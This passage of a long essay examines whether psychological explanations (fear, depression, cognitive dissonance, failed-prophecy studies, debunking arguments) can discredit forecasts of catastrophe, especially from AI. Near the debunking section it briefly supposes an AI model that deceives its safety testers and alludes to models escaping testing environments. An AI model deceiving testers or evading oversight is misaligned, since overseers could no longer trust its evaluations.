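Shermer applies this to November 2026, when Microsoft, several large American banks and the country's air traffic system all had outages within days. Some people suspected that terrorists, a hostile state or a rogue AI had caused them all. Shermer traces the Microsoft outage to a software bug, a surge in traffic and reduced server capacity, and the grounding of flights to a network that became overloaded during router upgrades. He does think AI has made hackers more effective.

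Shermer uses the diagnosis well here, because he first established that the outages had separate causes and then explained why people had connected them. His subtitle, "Why the end of the world is always near but never here," extends the explanation to predictions of doom in general. He can't take the first step with those predictions, because nobody can check the cause of an event that hasn't happened. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) is more careful. It looks for a common pattern behind fears of overpopulation, global warming and AI, but acknowledges that each prediction has its own reasoning, which needs to be assessed separately.

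### Seeing more threats as threats become rare

People whose society has made real progress might still feel that it is in crisis if they begin to count smaller problems as crises. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues found an effect of this kind in seven studies of Harvard students, reported in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018).

In the first study, 21 students each looked at 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and said whether each dot was blue. For some students, half the dots came from the blue end of the range throughout. For the others, the researchers gradually reduced that share to 6 percent after the first 200 dots. These students started to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. This happened even when the researchers warned students that blue dots would become rarer, and even when they told students to be consistent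 and offered $10 to the five most consistent. When blue dots became more common instead, students called fewer of the ambiguous dots blue.

Similarly, as threatening faces became rarer, 48 students began to see a threat in faces they had previously judged harmless. In the last study, 84 students decided whether to approve proposals for scientific research. As clearly unethical proposals fell from a third of the total to about 4 percent, the students rejected more of the ambiguous ones. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant that supposedly cures itching but actually causes it.

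Levari and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason why most people think the world is getting worse while poverty, illiteracy and infant mortality decline. That is speculation, though it is easy to imagine someone who has known only peace mistaking a border clash for the start of a world war. The effect fits the AI case badly because it depends on threats becoming rarer, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic both reported serious incidents in the summer of 2026. If such incidents are becoming more common, the dot experiment suggests that people will start to overlook the ambiguous ones. Extinction also has almost no borderline cases, so the effect could widen only what people count as a warning sign.

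Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, repeated the dot experiment and analyzed the answers of 51 people. As blue dots became rarer, participants who were told after each dot whether they had been right became stricter about what counted as blue. Only those who received no feedback became more lenient. Someone who predicts the end of humanity gets almost no feedback on whether he has judged the signs correctly, so he seems vulnerable to the same leniency. Still, both teams tested students and online volunteers on dots, shapes, faces and short proposals, and neither tested a forecaster of catastrophe.

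### Low mood

For a long time psychologists had evidence that depressed people might make more reliable forecasts. In 1979 Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson had students press a button that seemed to switch on a light but had no effect on it. *Mediating Role of Activity Level in the Depressive Realism Effect* recounts that mildly depressed students were better at noticing that they had no control, while the others consistently overestimated their influence. Psychologists named this "depressive realism." It suggested that cheerful people have comforting illusions that depressed people lack.

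*Illusions of causality*, a review from 2015, treats the result as well replicated but suggests that it arises because depressed people tend to be more passive. Someone who presses the button less often sees more of what the light does by itself, so she may judge her influence more accurately without thinking more realistically.

Then Dev, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Sadder ≠ Wiser*, failed to reproduce the finding. Don Moore, one of the researchers, said in a statement that "the evidence just isn’t there to sustain it" (The Medical Republic, *Sorry, depression doesn’t mean you’re more realistic*). A forecaster's low mood is therefore no reason to trust him more. But the failed replication doesn't show that depressed people judge worse, and a task about a light bulb would be weak evidence about forecasts of extinction in either case.

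A critic who attributes a prediction of doom to despair also has to show that the despair came before the prediction. *Every Day Feels Like a Funeral* (Torres, 2026) takes its title from a political scientist's reply when asked how he was doing. Torres argues that an era can have an "existential mood," which arises from what people assume about extinction, such as whether it is possible, how probable it is and how soon it could come. On this account, the belief produces the mood. Someone who concluded on good evidence that his children would not grow up would be miserable, and an acquaintance who met him afterwards might easily think the misery had caused the conclusion.

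### Who expects the world to end

For *End of world beliefs are common*, the psychologist Matthew Billet and colleagues surveyed more than 3,400 people in the United States and Canada. In their main American sample of 1,409, nearly a third expected the world to end within their lifetime, according to UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*. The researchers sought out people from several religious groups, so the share in the general population may differ.

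Researchers measured five features of people's beliefs about the end of the world: how near it is, whether humans will cause it, whether God or some other supernatural power will, how much control the respondent has over it, and whether it will be good or bad. *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) reports that Evangelical Protestants and Muslims tended to see the end more positively, as a step towards something better. Nonreligious people did not see it positively and thought it was further off than religious people did. Fear is therefore a poor explanation of the belief in general, since many who hold it are looking forward to the event. Billet told DW that such beliefs can help people cope with an uncertain world.

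Each participant then read about one kind of global danger, such as nuclear war, a pandemic or unregulated AI. Those who thought that the end was near, or that humans would cause it, rated the danger as more serious. Those who expected God to bring about the end were less willing to support extreme measures against the danger. These links remained after the researchers controlled for conspiratorial thinking and neuroticism, a lasting tendency towards anxiety and other negative emotions. So anxious temperament did not explain why people with these beliefs responded to danger as they did, although it might help to explain why they held the beliefs. The data are correlations, and the participants were members of the public whose forecasts, if they had any, were vague.

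The psychologist Karen Douglas suspects that some believers in an approaching apocalypse share traits with conspiracy theorists, according to Scientific American's *Psychology Reveals the Comforts of the Apocalypse*. Benjamin Dow, who studies conspiracy beliefs, writes in The Skeptic's *Don't let reasonable fear about AI's harms slip into another form* that people adopt conspiracy theories to satisfy needs for certainty, security and belonging, and that AI stirs up all of these needs. He is writing about claims of secret plots and accepts that many worries about AI are reasonable. He also notes that people can use talk of conspiracy to dismiss a warning, as when Donald Trump called warnings about rogue AI a "hoax."

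A forum post, *Paranoia, Cognitive Biases, and Catastrophic Thought Patterns*, connects extreme fear of AI with paranoid personality disorder, obsessive-compulsive disorder, generalized anxiety and the grandiosity of bipolar mania. It cites no data showing that these conditions are more common among people who predict disaster from AI than among other people. Most kinds of worry fit some psychiatric description, so without such data the list does not show that these conditions explain the predictions.

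### Errors that make a danger look smaller

Yudkowsky, who also warns against psychologizing opponents, lists several biases that lead people to neglect a catastrophe. One is optimism. Researchers asked psychology students to predict when they would finish their theses if everything went as badly as possible, and on average the students finished seven days later than they had predicted. People planning how to keep a dangerous technology under control may be just as optimistic.

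In an experiment by Bibb Latané and John Darley, smoke came into a room where participants were sitting. Of those who were alone, 75 percent reported it. When three participants sat together, someone reported it in only 38 percent of groups. When a participant sat with two people who were secretly working for the researchers and ignored the smoke, the participant reported it 10 percent of the time. Each person looks to the others to see whether there is an emergency and sees them looking calm. Yudkowsky thinks this may partly explain why people aren't doing more about a risk of extinction, even if the risk is real.

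People also respond weakly to the size of a disaster, a tendency psychologists call scope neglect. When researchers asked how much people would pay to save migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds, the average was $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. In another study, the stated risk of death from chlorinated drinking water rose 600-fold, but the amount people would pay to remove it only quadrupled.

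These findings help answer the argument that a danger can't be serious because so few people are alarmed. But they don't all show that people underestimate the chance of disaster. Scope neglect is about how much people care about a harm, and someone could estimate the chance of extinction correctly while caring far too little about it. The bystander experiments are about whether people act, though the calm of others can also persuade a person that nothing is wrong. The research on optimism and Engelmann's experiments with striped patches are the most directly relevant to how likely people think a harm is.

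In experiments reported in *It's the End of the World and I Feel Fine* (2016), people read an article predicting the end of humanity. Firm believers in an immortal soul resisted it less than people without that belief. Presumably some of the resistance came from fear, since a belief about souls has no bearing on whether the article was right. In three further studies, though, thinking about "symbolic immortality" made believers in a soul *more* resistant to scientific evidence for such a prediction.

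An overconfident person might be too certain of extinction or too certain of safety. When researchers asked people for ranges that they were 98 percent sure contained the right answer to a factual question, the right answer fell outside the range about 43 percent of the time. Yudkowsky offers himself as an example of overconfidence. He once gave a 90 percent chance that someone would develop AI between 2005 and 2025, with a peak in 2018. By 2006 he considered that statement "complete gibberish" and wondered where he had got the numbers. So at least one forecaster of catastrophe admits to this bias, but it doesn't show whether his worries were too great or too small.

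### When fear is unreasonable

Critics who call doom forecasters hysterical or paranoid mean that the forecasters' fear is out of proportion to the danger. As with the passenger afraid to board a plane, a critic can't judge that without some idea of how great the danger is.

Suppose a postman and a visitor both turn back at a garden gate, equally afraid of a large dog lying on the path. The postman knows the dog bites because it bit him in March. The visitor has never seen this dog but has met a hundred like it without trouble. The postman's fear is reasonable and the visitor's is probably excessive, because they know different things about the dog.

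The visitor's fear may still match the danger, since the dog does bite, but only by luck, because nothing he knows supports it. "Excessive" can therefore mean more fear than the danger warrants or more than the person's evidence warrants, and the visitor's fear is excessive only in the second sense. A critic who calls a fear excessive has to consider either how dangerous the dog is or how dangerous it should seem to someone with the visitor's experience.

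The forum post about paranoia accepts that fear of nuclear war during the Cold War was rational because the weapons were "tangible and observable," but treats extreme fear of AI as a likely symptom because the threat is still hypothetical. The post distinguishes the two fears by judging how real the dangers are, and the psychiatric terms add nothing to that judgment.

The same difficulty arises for anyone who thinks the public is too calm. In *Why Doesn't the Risk of AI Wiping Out Humanity Feel More Frightening?*, Wiggins (2026) imagines a new kind of nuclear power that gives the world cheap energy but has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone within 50 years. He thinks most people would hold off. He then asks why comparable claims about AI have caused so little alarm. His answer involves the affect heuristic, our tendency to respond to risks that stir our emotions. Wiggins says he doesn't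 want to discuss whether the estimates are reasonable, but the public's calm would hardly need explaining if the true chance were one in a billion.

The costs of a mistake matter too, as they do for the smoke detector. Let p be the probability that a danger is real, L the loss from ignoring a real danger, and C the cost of a needless precaution. Taking the precaution is worthwhile when pL is greater than (1 − p)C, which means when

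p > C / (C + L)

If a bite would be 99 times as bad as a wasted trip to the gate, the visitor should go home whenever the chance of a bite is above 1 in 100, even if he thinks the dog is almost certainly harmless. Shermer's Lucy can likewise sensibly run from the grass while thinking the noise is probably the wind. Her caution is justified because a false alarm does little harm, but that doesn't make a predator any more likely. A forecaster who predicts that we will all be dead by 2030 because it is better to be safe than sorry is treating a reason for precautions as evidence for the prediction.

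A critic who says people are too easily alarmed also needs a value for p. Fessler and colleagues make a similar point about credulity, which they expect to be helpful in dangerous places and to do more harm than good in safe ones. For AI, people also disagree about how much harm precaution would do, since a long delay would mean doing without whatever good the technology might have done.

A better way to criticize a fear is to check whether it responds to evidence. Suppose the dog's owner muzzles it and leads it indoors, and the visitor remains just as frightened. Something is wrong with his fear, whether or not the dog bites. The critic doesn't need to estimate how dangerous the dog was to begin with, only to agree that a muzzled dog indoors is less dangerous than a loose one on the path.

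This is a fair reply, and it may apply to some frightened forecasters. It is harder to apply to them than to the visitor, because people disagree about what evidence should reassure a forecaster the way a muzzle should reassure the visitor. Suppose a new AI model passes all its safety tests and Hubinger's estimate stays above 10 percent. He might be too frightened to take in good news, or he might think that a model capable of deceiving its testers would also pass, so the result should not reassure anyone much. To show that fear is keeping his estimate high, a critic would have to answer that argument, which is about AI rather than his psychology.

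A fear that never changes with the evidence is no guide to whether the danger is real, just as a smoke alarm that sounds constantly is no guide to whether the house is on fire. The danger may still be real. Calm can also be unresponsive to evidence. Someone who had no concerns about AI before the incidents of summer 2026 and has none now may have good reasons for discounting those incidents, but he should be able to say what would have worried him.

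## Why forecasters go on after failed predictions

The plainest evidence against a doom prediction is that its date passes without the disaster. Some forecasters then choose a new date or repeat the warning, and critics often treat this as proof that the forecasters never cared about evidence. The best-known explanation of such persistence comes from a study of a flying saucer group near Chicago in 1954, but recently opened records show that the study was badly flawed.

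### Dorothy Martin's flood

Dorothy Martin, a housewife in Oak Park, Illinois, believed that extraterrestrials sent her messages by guiding her hand as she wrote. Based on these messages, she predicted that a flood would devastate North America on December 21, 1954, and that flying saucers would rescue her and her followers beforehand. Her most important followers were Charles Laughead, a doctor at Michigan State University's student health center, and his wife Lillian. Three psychologists, Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, joined the group with several paid observers, all posing as believers. They published their account in 1956 as *When Prophecy Fails*.

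According to the book, the group made little effort to win converts before the flood was due and turned away most reporters. The saucers did not come. Early on December 21, Martin announced a new message that God had called off the flood because the group had spread so much light. Members who had been avoiding the press now telephoned newspapers themselves and invited the public to hear them sing carols on Christmas Eve.

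Festinger explained this with *cognitive dissonance*, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with one another or with what they have done. Laughead had lost his job for promoting Martin's teachings. If he gave up the prophecy, he would have to admit that he had lost it for nothing. It was easier to accept an excuse for the failure and then seek converts, each of whom would make the belief seem more likely to be true. Festinger and his colleagues expected this reaction only when people believed deeply, had done things that were hard to undo, had made a prediction specific enough to fail, could not deny that it had failed, and had other believers to support them.

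### What the researchers' notes show

The independent scholar Thomas Kelly read the researchers' notes in a newly unsealed box of Festinger's papers. Kelly (2025) concludes in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* that the book's central claims are false and that its authors knew it.

Martin's group had been looking for converts for months. A magazine called *Roundhouse* printed Laughead's announcement of the flood in September 1954, although the book says that nobody published it. Martin was planning a book of her teachings, and the police had taken an interest in her efforts to recruit high school students. Festinger and Schachter themselves used the phrase "a vigorous attempt to sell those kids" for a session before the flood was due, when Laughead and others tried to persuade five teenage boys. The psychologists also counted similar events differently. They treated the more than an hour Martin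 spent explaining the prophecy to a man selling cemetery plots as part of a period of little recruiting, but when she did much the same with an Air Force sergeant on December 18, after a first promised pickup had failed, they presented it as evidence of how hard she was trying.

The researchers also influenced the group they were observing. Martin called Riecken "Brother Henry" and told him he was God's favorite son. When the saucers failed to arrive, she produced a first message to explain their absence, and Riecken mocked it and left the house. Laughead followed him out. Riecken said his faith was failing and asked for help, and Laughead gave a long speech in which he said, "I can't afford to doubt." Riecken thought the speech confirmed Festinger's theory. He then went back inside and announced that his doubts were gone. Martin brightened and began to write the message about the light.

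Kelly holds Riecken responsible for both the speech and the message. Kelly is right about the speech, which Riecken had asked for. Riecken's responsibility for the message is less certain, because Martin had already tried to explain the failure once and might well have tried again without him. But nobody can now know how the group would have behaved on its own.

On Christmas Day another paid observer saw no recruiting, and the group soon broke up. In 1955 Martin told the editor of a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected a saucer to pick her up physically. She later taught for many years as Sister Thedra, and none of the 24 volumes of her teachings defends the prophecy or the message that replaced it.

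Kelly calls Martin's remark a recantation, but it sounds more like a reinterpretation, especially since Laughead suggested that perhaps their spirits had been lifted instead. Martin and the Laugheads also went on believing in messages from space. The historian Aaron Gulyas, interviewed for The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, thinks Kelly should have given this more weight, and doubts that the study's flaws do much to weaken the idea of cognitive dissonance. Kelly has a good answer to the first point, which is that Festinger and his colleagues used the example of the Millerites, Americans who expected Christ to return in 1844, and thought the failure refuted their sect and not Christianity as a whole. By that standard, belief in the flood and in its cancellation had to survive in Martin's group, and there is little sign of either belief after the first weeks.

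### Other groups whose prophecies failed

Researchers who looked for the same pattern elsewhere mostly didn't find it. *When the Bombs Drop* (Balch, Farnsworth and Wilkins, 1983) describes an earlier study of a Christian sect that expected a nuclear attack. Of 135 believers who entered fallout shelters, 103 stayed underground for 42 days, until their prophet told them to come out. They were plainly committed, but they didn't try to win converts afterwards. Kelly cites two studies that found failed dates reduced recruiting by Jehovah's Witnesses.

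Besides his claim about recruiting, Festinger claimed that groups usually survive a failed prophecy, and many scholars of religion accept this. Melton (1985), in *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation*, argues that outsiders exaggerate how much a date matters to a group that also has rituals, friendships and a whole view of the universe. Members typically decide that the event did happen, but invisibly. In 1814 the English prophet Joanna Southcott, aged 64, announced that she would bear a holy child named Shiloh. She showed signs of pregnancy but had no baby, and died soon afterwards. George Turner, one of her followers, offered an explanation that nobody could check, that Shiloh had gone straight from the womb to heaven, and most of the movement stayed. Turner then predicted that Shiloh would return in 1820, and he lost his credibility when that didn't happen.

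Kelly (2025) surveys such cases in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* and argues that a failed prophecy usually ends the group. Survivors are overrepresented because scholars can visit a group that still exists, but one that broke up within a week leaves hardly anyone to interview. Kelly also reports that, of five groups Melton offered as survivors, two fell apart immediately, one lost many of its members, and the fate of another cannot be verified. Groups did better when they based the prophecy on a widely accepted authority such as the Bible, probably because believers could then blame their reading of the text and keep their faith in it.

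Defenders of cognitive dissonance theory reply that it doesn't depend on Martin's case. Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones (2026), in *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism*, answer a critical New Yorker article by pointing to thousands of later experiments. In one, Christians read an article saying that Jesus was not the son of God, and those who believed it then expressed stronger faith in his divinity. In a large 2024 replication, people who wrote an essay against their own opinion moved towards the essay's view, as expected, but those who had more choice about writing it did not move further. Dissonance theorists had expected them to, because people who have no choice can blame the experimenter for what they wrote. The Harmon-Joneses object that even the low-choice group felt they had a fair amount of choice.

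They also say that Festinger never claimed that belief always grows stronger after a failed prediction, or that it stays stronger permanently. This protects the theory but makes it less useful to critics of doom predictions. Cognitive dissonance may well be real, and some forecasters may persist because of it, but the famous example no longer supports the idea that people generally respond to a failed prediction by believing more strongly.

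### Leland Jensen's twenty dates

Some leaders keep making predictions after earlier ones fail. Leland Jensen, a chiropractor in Missoula, Montana, founded a small sect that broke from the mainstream Baha'i faith. He predicted that a nuclear war would begin on April 29, 1980, and kill a third of humanity in its first hour. In *Fifteen Years of Failed Prophecy*, Balch, Domitrovich and colleagues (1997) counted twenty failed predictions by 1995. Jensen made two of them, and his deputy, Neal Chase, made the other eighteen with Jensen's approval. Most of Chase's predictions were about a nuclear bomb in New York.

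Jensen and Chase had an explanation for every failure. They said that the event had happened spiritually, that something else had fulfilled the prophecy, or that they had miscalculated. They also said that a prediction based on research was not a prophecy from God, that they had a duty to warn people even when unsure, that God had granted a reprieve, or that the date had been a test of faith. Chase predicted that terrorists would bomb New York on November 29, 1992. When a conventional bomb went off at the World Trade Center three months later, he found a verse in Daniel about lives prolonged "for a season and a time," decided that a season was three months, and declared himself correct to the second. In October 1994, after many more failures, he claimed "a 100 percent track record!"

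Their followers reacted differently. Before the 1980 date they had built shelters and handed out thousands of leaflets. At the first meeting after it, Jensen urged them to teach as never before and brought a large box of books for them to distribute, but nobody took any, and recruiting stopped. *When the Bombs Drop* draws on 41 interviews from the following eight months. According to its summary, social circumstances shaped these reactions more than psychological forces did. Nobody left for six months, and those who eventually left usually gave reasons other than the failed prediction, such as quarrels over doctrine.

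By the time Jensen predicted that Halley's comet would strike the earth, in 1986, members were offering excuses in advance. One suggested that God might be using the comet to distract people from asteroids. In the 1990s, most members ignored the dates and spent their time on committees, a choir and a television show. A former officer of the sect told Balch and colleagues that people would be "really shocked" if a prediction came true. Someone who read only the press releases would have thought the whole group still expected the end.

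Balch and colleagues think that cognitive dissonance explains the two leaders fairly well but their followers badly. Another possible explanation for the leaders is that they had more to lose. A follower who stopped believing in the dates could keep his friends and his faith, but Jensen had written that any religion unable to predict the exact moment of the apocalypse lacked divine guidance. He could hardly admit he had been wrong without giving up his authority, whatever he privately believed.

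### How experts explain their misses

Experts with no religious commitments make similar excuses. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts about politics and economics from 284 experts over nearly two decades, and in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) he lists seven ways they defended the ones that failed. Experts might say that the conditions they had assumed were never met, that an outside shock had upset everything, that the event almost happened, or that it was still going to happen. They might also call politics too unpredictable for one miss to prove anything, say that they had made the right mistake because the opposite error would have been worse, or point out that unlikely things sometimes happen.

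Any of these can be true, so using one isn't proof of bias. Tetlock had better evidence of bias. Experts whose forecasts had come true rarely said that they had almost been wrong, although some of them must have been. He had also asked some experts in advance how probable an outcome would be if their own view of the situation was correct, and how probable if a rival view was. The ratio of the two answers, called the likelihood ratio, determines how far the outcome should change someone's mind. Experts who turned out to be wrong changed their minds much less than they should have, given those answers.

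Ehrlich used several of the defences Tetlock describes. In *The Population Bomb Revisited* (2009), he and Anne Ehrlich conceded that they had underestimated the Green Revolution, the spread of high-yield wheat and rice. This is the outside-shock defence, but it is weak here because India harvested a record wheat crop in 1968, the year *The Population Bomb* appeared. They also regretted including scenarios, which readers had taken for predictions, but the sentence about hundreds of millions starving in the 1970s was in the prologue, not in a scenario. In 2015 Ehrlich told The New York Times that timing means something very different to an ecologist than to an average person, which is the defence that the event is still coming.

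In *The Population Explosion* (1990), the Ehrlichs had gone further, writing that the population bomb had already detonated and citing the many people who had died of hunger since 1968. This resembles Jensen's claim that something else had fulfilled the prophecy. The deaths were real, but the world's death rate fell instead of rising as Paul Ehrlich had forecast. He had attached no conditions to his forecast, so he could not explain its failure by saying that they had not been met.

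Ehrlich may have had a better excuse for losing a bet. In 1980 he and two colleagues bet the economist Julian Simon that five metals would be more expensive in ten years, after adjusting for inflation. The metals became cheaper, and Ehrlich mailed Simon a check for $576.07. The economists Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski later calculated in *Luck or Skill?* (2010) that Ehrlich would have won the same bet in more than half of the other decades since 1900. He could fairly say he was unlucky, though this doesn't excuse his forecast of famine.

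By 2009 the Ehrlichs thought that the most serious flaw in *The Population Bomb* might be that it was too optimistic about the future. This fits Festinger's description of believers whose conviction grows after a prediction fails. But the Ehrlichs also cited new problems, including climate change, and they could be right about those even though they were wrong about famine.

### When a good forecaster should keep being wrong

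These explanations all assume that a forecaster who is repeatedly wrong has something to explain. He may not. Suppose that clearing a riverside campsite for a night costs $1,000, and that a flood would do $100,000 of damage if the warden hadn't cleared it. As with the dog at the gate, a precaution can be sensible even when the danger is unlikely. This time its cost C is due whether or not the danger is real, so if L is the loss it prevents and p is the probability of a flood, the warden should clear the site when

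p > C / L

which here means when the probability of a flood is above 1 percent.

Suppose that the warden clears the site whenever the chance of a flood is 5 percent, and that he is well calibrated, meaning that floods follow 5 percent of the warnings he gives at that level. He will be wrong 19 times out of 20. Twenty warnings cost $20,000 and save $100,000 on average, so he is doing his job well. If the warnings are independent, the chance that all twenty fail is

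0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

After that many failed warnings in a row, the campers will probably think he is a nervous fool. He would have to give 59 warnings before the chance that all of them were wrong fell below 5 percent.

A forecaster who had said 90 percent each time would be in a very different position. If he were well calibrated, the chance of five independent failures in a row would be

0.1⁵ = 0.00001

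or one in 100,000. If the events really had a 5 percent chance each, five failures would have a probability of about 0.77, roughly 77,000 times higher. Anyone who had taken his figures seriously should stop. The warden's twenty failures, on the other hand, are only about 2.8 times as probable if floods never happen as they are if he is right about the 5 percent.

We can learn little from a forecaster's persistence unless he stated a probability before the event, since anyone can say afterwards that he only meant 5 percent. Jensen and Chase presented their dates as practically certain, so one failure should have been enough to make them stop. Ehrlich's prologue was almost as definite. Hubinger gave only a probability of more than 10 percent, so if humanity is still here in 2036, he could reasonably issue a similar warning for the next ten years.

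The calculation leaves out two things. Campers who have packed up twenty times for nothing may ignore the next warning, and the warden should count that as a harm of false alarms, which raises his threshold for issuing a warning. His warnings may also not be independent. If all twenty relied on the same faulty gauge, they would tend to fail together, and their failure would be strong evidence against the gauge but weak evidence about whether he had used its readings sensibly. Ehrlich's famine forecasts all assumed that food production could not keep up with population, so they were closer to one large error than to several small ones.

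### The argument from past failures

A track-record argument is that a prediction is probably false because similar predictions failed. For example, someone might argue that people have been predicting the end of the world for thousands of years and it is still here, so the latest prediction will probably fail too. This argument does not depend on why forecasters persist.

In 2024, the blogger Scott Alexander criticized a weak version of the argument from past mistakes, namely that we needn't fear AI because earlier generations were wrong to fear coffee. He could not find an interpretation that worked. One mistaken fear shows that fears can be mistaken, which nobody denies. To show that they usually are, someone would have to count the cases, including catastrophes that did happen, such as the Black Death, the Second World War and AIDS. A defender might answer that hardly anyone predicted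 those long in advance. If so, those catastrophes don't improve the record of people who predict doom, but they do show that disasters can arrive without much warning. If the claim is instead that most new technologies turn out well, we would need to know whether AI is like the others.

Failed predictions are hard to count because a warning that leads people to prevent a disaster can look like a false alarm. In the 1970s and 1980s, chemists warned that refrigerants and aerosol sprays were destroying the ozone layer. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals responsible, and the worst of the predicted damage never happened. The Year 2000 bug may be another example.

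But forecasters can abuse this defence. In her last message, Martin claimed to have prevented the flood, and Jensen said that God kept granting reprieves. The ozone case is different because there was evidence of the danger apart from the warning. Scientists had measured the thinning of the ozone layer and worked out the chemistry. The evidence is mixed for the Year 2000 bug, because many small businesses that did little to fix it had few problems.

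If a prediction of human extinction had come true, nobody would be here to count it. Anyone who checks past predictions of extinction will therefore find only failures, whether the forecasters were foolish or were right about a serious risk that humanity happened to survive. These failures seem to be no evidence for either possibility.

Some philosophers disagree. A prisoner who survives a firing squad could not have observed his own death, but he is surely right to suspect that the marksmen meant to miss. Similarly, humanity's long survival may be some evidence that the risk has been low. I don't consider this dispute settled, but it affects only predictions of disasters that would leave no survivors. It doesn't affect Ehrlich's prediction of famines or Jensen's of war, because many people would have survived to record them.

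The argument also assumes that the new prediction is similar to the old ones, but whether it is depends on which old ones we choose. If we group together everyone who has announced the end of the world, Coxon's warning belongs with Martin's, and the group's record is terrible. It belongs with the ozone warnings if we group together specialists who were worried about their own field's products, whose record is mixed. We can't choose between these groups by their records, so we have to look at how each forecaster reached the prediction and what evidence there was for it.

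Even if we accept the least flattering comparison, past failures can't bring the probability down to zero. A standard rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace estimates the chance that something will happen next time, when it has happened s times in n similar cases and we know nothing else, as

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

After a hundred failures and no successes, this gives 1/102, or about 1 percent. That is close to the level at which the warden should clear the campsite, but far below Hubinger's 10 percent. To get from 1 percent to 10, he would need evidence about AI that is around 11 times as probable if the danger is real as if it isn't. We can't tell from the hundred failures whether he has such evidence, because that is a question about AI.

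Used this way, a track record is a reasonable starting point, and it has the advantage over explanations from fear, vanity or cognitive dissonance that it requires no psychology. If a barometer has pointed to "storm" on twenty fine days, its owner should stop relying on it, even if he doesn't know what is wrong with it. Similarly, Ehrlich's record is a good reason to give little weight to his predictions about famine.

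## Debunking arguments and what they can show about a risk

Some critics start with a supposed fault in the forecaster and conclude that the forecast deserves less confidence. Philosophers call this a debunking argument when the supposed fault is that the belief's cause has no suitable connection with its truth. A critic can also distrust a forecaster without diagnosing the fault, just as someone can stop relying on a faulty barometer without knowing what is wrong with it.

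Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, gives the standard form, in which S is a person, p is a claim and X is a cause:

- Causal premise: X explains S's belief that p.
- Epistemic premise: X is an off-track process, meaning one that does not track the truth.
- Conclusion: S's belief that p is unjustified.

Flipping a coin to decide what to believe is a clear case of an off-track cause. Most such causes are less random, and Kahane's examples include self-interest, vanity and pessimism.

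Suppose a programmer who lies awake worrying about her daughter comes to believe that AI will probably kill everyone before the girl grows up. A critic says that fear for her daughter explains this belief, and that a parent's fear does not track what AI will do. If both claims are true, her belief is unjustified.

That conclusion is about the programmer, and like any undercutting defeater, it leaves open whether the belief is false. Kahane calls debunking arguments "purely negative" and adds that people on both sides of a dispute may have beliefs with off-track causes. Some philosophers hold that debunking arguments defeat themselves. Even the conclusion about the programmer will be hard for the critic to establish, because both premises require more than they seem to.

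### How much of the belief the cause explains

Every belief has some causes that have nothing to do with its truth. Kahane suggests that if Einstein had been a better musician, he might never have taken up physics or come to believe the theory of relativity, but this is no reason to doubt the theory.

The causal premise therefore has to mean more than that the fear played a part. Kahane requires the off-track cause to explain so much that it leaves "no space" for causes that would track the truth. He illustrates this with the speculation that Karl Marx's views on alienation came from his painful skin disease, which supposedly causes self-loathing. Even if they did, the disease may only have drawn his attention to something he had independent reason to believe. It may instead have produced the belief and led him to look for reasons, and he may then have found good ones that sustained it, which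 Kahane calls post hoc justification. Or the reasons may have seemed good to Marx only because of the disease, which is post hoc rationalization. The debunking argument works only in this last case.

The programmer could be in any of these positions. Her daughter's birth may have led her to read research she would otherwise have ignored. She may have panicked first, read afterwards, and found arguments that would convince a calm reader. Or she may have believed every alarming paper and skimmed every reassuring one. The critic knows that she became frightened for her child and then predicted disaster, but that is true in all three cases.

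### Whether different evidence would have changed the belief

Kahane relies on an intuitive understanding of what it means for a process to track the truth. In *The Epistemology of Debunking Argumentation* (*Philosophical Quarterly*, 2022), Egeland considers several attempts to define this more exactly and finds counterexamples to each.

The philosopher Richard Joyce holds that a belief loses its justification if we can fully explain why someone holds it without assuming that it is true. Beliefs about the future are a problem for this view. Following Shaun Nichols, Egeland imagines believing that he will go to work at 8 a.m. tomorrow. His intentions and expectations fully explain the belief, and he has good reason to hold it even if a train strike will stop him from going.

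Any forecast can be explained without assuming that it will come true, because the predicted event hasn't happened yet and can't have caused the forecast. For example, an astronomer's calculations explain why she expects an eclipse in twenty years, and the eclipse itself has no role in the explanation. Since this holds for correct forecasts too, a critic who explains why people expect AI to kill everyone without supposing that it will hasn't distinguished their forecast from a correct one.

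Another proposed test is that a belief is unjustified if the person would still hold it were it false. Egeland objects with a case from White (2010), *You just believe that because*. A jury has fingerprints, an eyewitness and matching DNA. If someone had framed the defendant and planted all of it, the jurors would have the same evidence and would still believe that nobody had framed him. By this test, they aren't justified in believing that he wasn't framed, and so aren't justified in believing that he is guilty, which is absurd.

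The jurors would have changed their minds if the fingerprints hadn't matched. This suggests asking of any belief, as we did of the visitor's fear of the dog, whether different evidence would have changed it. Kahane describes a doting mother who fails this test, because she admires whatever her son does and would have admired him just as much for doing the opposite. To apply the test to the programmer, we can imagine that OpenAI and Anthropic had spent the summer of 2026 reporting that their models stayed inside every testing environment. If she would still have predicted catastrophe with the same confidence, the critic has a good case. If those reports would have reassured her, her fear was not the whole explanation for her prediction.

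Nobody can rerun that summer, so the critic has to rely on indirect signs, such as whether the programmer's estimate has ever gone down, but he would at least be looking for the right thing. She shouldn't have to show that she would have known if AI were harmless but every visible sign of danger were the same, because no forecaster could do that.

### One believer or all of them

The S in Kahane's schema is a single person. If the argument succeeds against the programmer, the critic still has to make it separately for Hubinger, whose belief has its own causes, and for Hinton. The critic might fail with Yudkowsky, who says his worry came from working through the problems and not from fear.

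A critic could save time by finding a cause that affects everyone who holds the view. But a cause that also affects nearly everyone else, such as films about robots, can't fully explain why these people hold it.

A critic would do better to find out who learned the view from whom. If a hundred people predict disaster because they all trusted one blogger, and the blogger made his prediction out of vanity, the critic can discount all their predictions except those of people who checked his claim. If three researchers reached the prediction independently and by different routes, debunking one of them does not weaken the case made by the other two.

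### Causes that block and causes that undermine

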